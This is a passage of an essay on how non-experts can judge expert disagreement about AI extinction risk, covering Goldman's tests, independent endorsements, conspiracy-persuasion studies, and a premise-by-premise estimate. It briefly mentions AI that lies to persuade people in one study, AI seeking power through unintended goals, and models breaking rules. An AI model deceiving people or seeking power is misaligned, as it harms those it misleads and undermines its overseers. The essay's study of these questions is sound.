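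A reader can test whether they are in Alexander's position by reading LeCun, then Yampolskiy, then LeCun again. If each seems obviously right until the reader turns to the other, the reader's conviction is a poor guide to who is right on this subject. It may be a better guide if the reader can identify a premise that one of the two failed to defend.

### Goldman's five tests

A reader who decides to defer still has to choose between experts who disagree. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use. The last column below applies them to AI risk, which he did not discuss.

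| Evidence | When it helps | Difficulty with AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | The novice can follow them, or can see who answers objections better | One side may have more people preparing answers |
| Agreement from other experts | The others would sometimes have noticed a mistake | Many of them influence each other |
| Credentials and ratings | Those who award them are competent on this question | No single field covers every premise |
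| Interests and biases | Only one of the experts has a reason to mislead | People on both sides may have something to gain |
| Track record | The novice can check earlier predictions | Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time |

Goldman thinks novices can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because much of it consists of what he calls esoteric statements, which only specialists can assess. But a novice may notice that only one of two experts manages to rebut every point. Goldman treats this as an inconclusive sign of greater knowledge. He trusts quick, polished replies even less, since people can be coached to give them.

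The selection effect weakens this test further. One of the forecasters Sempere quotes compares AI risk with religious apologetics, the defense of a faith by argument. There are many more full-time Christian apologists than full-time opponents of Christianity, so apologists have an answer to every common objection and sincerely feel that they are winning. Biologists who debate creationists also have long lists of answers, and they are right. So one side may have better answers only because it has spent more time on them. Many of the arguments against AI risk were hasty in 2022, but critics such as Thorstad have since spent more time on the subject, which makes a comparison of the two sides fairer than it was.

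Financial interests are easier to look up. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because other experts in the field will have them too and outsiders can hardly detect them. Researchers whose funding depends on AI being dangerous, or on its being safe, could have such a bias.

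Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it happens. If an expert is repeatedly right about such things, a novice can infer that the expert knows something without understanding how. Anyone can check forecasts of AI progress in the same way, but in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their views on extinction.

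People can also check whether someone's past confidence was justified at the time. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* applies this check to the idea of a fast take-off, a sudden jump from modest AI to vastly superhuman AI. It argues that nobody in the early or mid-2000s should have been very confident of such a jump, because the case for it had large gaps. Other writers later published arguments for gradual progress that a number of people found persuasive. If this is right, it is a reason to discount Yudkowsky's certainty more than his reasoning. But seeing the gaps in an argument takes some knowledge of the subject, so a novice would have to trust someone else's verdict on them.

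### Why copied endorsements add nothing

Statements with hundreds of signatures rely on Goldman's second test, agreement from other experts. Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 2% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 49. If an expert is three times as likely to endorse the claim when it is true as when it is false, the expert's endorsement raises the odds to 3 to 49, or 5.8%. If a second, equally reliable expert independently reaches the same view, the odds triple again to 9 to 49, or 15.5%.

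If the second expert endorses whatever the first one does, the estimate should stay at 5.8%. Goldman proved this by splitting the evidence into two factors. If X is the first expert's endorsement and Y the second's, the two together multiply the odds by:

[P(X if true) / P(X if false)] × [P(Y given X, if true) / P(Y given X, if false)]

A devoted follower of a guru agrees with him whether he is right or wrong, so both probabilities in the second factor are 1 and the factor has no effect. The same is true if the follower agrees 80% of the time when the guru is right and 80% of the time when he is wrong. The second endorsement counts only if the person giving it would have been less likely to agree had the first expert been wrong.

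That can be true even if the two experts have met. One can listen to the other's reasons, look for objections the other missed, and agree only after answering them. Such an endorsement might be one and a half times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which would raise the estimate from 5.8% to 8.4%. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could assume experts are independent unless they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person.

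The Center for AI Safety's statement shows how much the independence of sources matters. If its signatories were fully independent and each signature tripled the odds that the claim is true, the first five alone would raise a reader's probability from 2% to 83%, and the rest would make the claim practically certain. Hardly anyone counts the signatures this way, and rightly so, because many of the signatories have read the same books and worked in the same laboratories. Schneier's case shows that a signature can also mean less than it seems to. Sempere reports that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI, and he suspects social pressure. They may also have heard good arguments there, but either way their opinions aren't independent of their neighbours'.

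A list of names also doesn't show how many people declined to sign. A list of 350 names is much more impressive if the organisers approached 400 people than if they approached 10,000. The large surveys of researchers are better in this respect because they report how many people were invited and include those who answered 0%.

Doubters also copy each other. A hundred people who repeat LeCun's remark that AI has no desire to dominate provide about as much evidence as LeCun alone. Goldman makes a similar point about creationists. He thinks they depend more heavily on a few leaders than evolutionary biologists do, so outnumbering the biologists would not make them more credible.

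### Can people tell good arguments from bad ones?

Engaging with an argument is a good way to form beliefs only if sound arguments persuade people more than unsound ones. Two 2026 studies, neither about AI risk, tested something close to this by having people discuss conspiracy theories with an AI.

The first study, *Just the Facts*, tested an AI's case against conspiracy theories with and without the evidence, and its results are encouraging. Its two experiments included 2,193 people in total. In the first, the full case lowered belief by an average of 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, while the version without facts or counterarguments lowered it by only 3.8. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference. In the second experiment, a single written message tailored to the person's belief had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

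Trust in the source played a small part. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even the views of those with fairly low trust shifted nearly 11 points more than those of a control group that discussed something else. So evidence can change the minds of people who don't much trust its source, even on a subject where evidence isn't supposed to persuade them.

But the researchers had chosen which side the AI argued for, and that side was nearly always the true one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both sides in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against it and was free to lie. In the first experiment, the AI lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against the theory and raised it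 by 13.6 when arguing for it. The difference between the sizes of these effects could easily be due to chance. About 91% of the theories across the first three experiments were false, according to an automated fact-check.

People also rated the misleading AI's arguments as slightly stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it told them more they hadn't heard before. They were responding to what looked like facts, which they couldn't check during the conversation. Alexander had the same problem with Velikovsky, and this study found it in a sample of over a thousand people.

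Other results from the same study are more hopeful:

- When Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate information, it raised belief by only 4.6 points, but still lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against a theory.
- The AI moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, and only 7% when it argued in favour.
- After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

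The last result came from an uneven comparison, because the correction came second and the researchers told people that the first AI had misled them. Instructing the AI to be accurate didn't fully solve the problem, since it could still raise belief a little by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. Even a reader who checks every fact can therefore be misled by what an author leaves out.

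These results may not carry over to AI risk. Most of the conspiracy theories were about past events, and an AI arguing against them could draw on decades of investigation. The argument that AI could cause human extinction is a forecast, and many of its premises have little direct evidence for or against them. Still, the studies suggest that a reader should hear from both sides and check some of the facts before taking a feeling of conviction seriously.

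### Failed prophecies and religion

Some people dismiss AI risk without examining the case for it because it resembles religion. Believers in the end times also expect an immensely powerful being, a final catastrophe and perhaps a paradise for those who prepare. People have predicted the end of the world many times, and those predictions have been wrong.

The record of failed predictions is a fair place to start. If 200 earlier predictions had all failed (an invented number), Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, would give the next one this chance of coming true:

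(0 + 1) / (200 + 2) ≈ 0.5%

The 0.5% figure is only a starting estimate, and evidence should change it. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't would raise the estimate to about 5%.

The failed prophecies show most clearly that people often predict the end of the world without good reason, so another prediction is weak evidence by itself. Like a financial motive, this affects only how much the warning is worth as testimony, not whether AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them. Researchers can run experiments on that question, which the followers of most prophets could not do with their own claims.

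The comparison is fairest when the two cases share a feature that made the earlier predictions unreliable. For example, a group might keep moving the date without explaining its mistake, treat doubt as a moral failing, or rely on one leader for all its opinions. Sempere, who was involved with a rationality camp for young people, makes a complaint of this kind. He thought that keeping people away from their normal lives made them more receptive to strange ideas, whether or not the ideas were right. That is a reason to give less weight to beliefs people formed at the camp, but not to discount a machine-learning researcher who reached a similar view from test results.

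Comparing warnings about AI to doomsday prophecy replaces analysis when the comparison rests on imagery. A story about superintelligence can sound like the Book of Revelation because both are about the end of the world, but any real threat of extinction would sound like that too, as nuclear war did. Someone using a base rate can say what evidence would change their mind, so asking is one way to tell which kind of comparison they are making. If they would answer any evidence with "that's what the cults say", they aren't estimating the risk.

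The record of past warnings also depends on which warnings are counted. Predictions of the end of the world have all failed, but scientists who warned about their own fields have sometimes been right. A sceptic who compares AI warnings only with failed doomsday predictions should be able to explain why Hinton and Bengio belong with the prophets rather than with other scientists.

### Checking a few premises

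A non-expert doesn't have to choose between trusting someone and assessing the whole argument. It is possible to borrow estimates for most premises and check one or two. Imagine a reader who gives the five steps of the shortened version of Carlsmith's argument these probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps hold:

| Step | Probability | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People build highly capable AI | 90% | Borrowed from AI researchers |
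| It pursues goals | 90% | Borrowed from AI researchers |
| Some of its goals are unintended | 70% | Borrowed, plus news of one incident |
| It seeks power because of them | 20% | The reader's own guess |
| People fail to stop it for good | 40% | The reader's own guess |

The product of these is about 4.5%. Even certainty about the first step would raise it only to 5%, so the reader has little to gain from another article on how fast AI is improving. Doubling the fourth step to 40% would double the total to 9%. It makes sense to spend an evening on the fourth step, where the reader is least sure and new information could change the total most.

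That evening might go as follows:

1. Read one careful author who accepts the premise and one who rejects it, such as Carlsmith and Thorstad.
2. Write down the point on which they actually disagree.
3. Look for a fact that bears on it and that someone other than the speaker can confirm. The July 2026 incident is useful here because it involved a second company, and so are experiments whose authors report how often models broke the rules.
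4. Ask whether the fact would have been just as likely if the premise were false.
5. Change the estimate, or leave it alone, before looking at what anyone famous thinks.

The last item keeps the reader's judgment at least partly independent. The reader can then usefully compare the total with what researchers and forecasters say. If the reader has arrived at 4.5% and the researchers' median is between 5% and 10%, the difference needs no explanation. If the reader has arrived at 0.001% or 95%, one of the steps is probably responsible, and the reader should find it and ask whether they know something that most researchers don't. They might, but someone who has spent one evening on the subject should expect the mistake to be their own more often than not.

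Some readers won't have even an evening to spend on the arguments, or will find every author convincing, as Alexander did with ancient history. They can reasonably adopt the researchers' range. If they tell other people their estimate, they should say where they got it, so that nobody counts it as independent.
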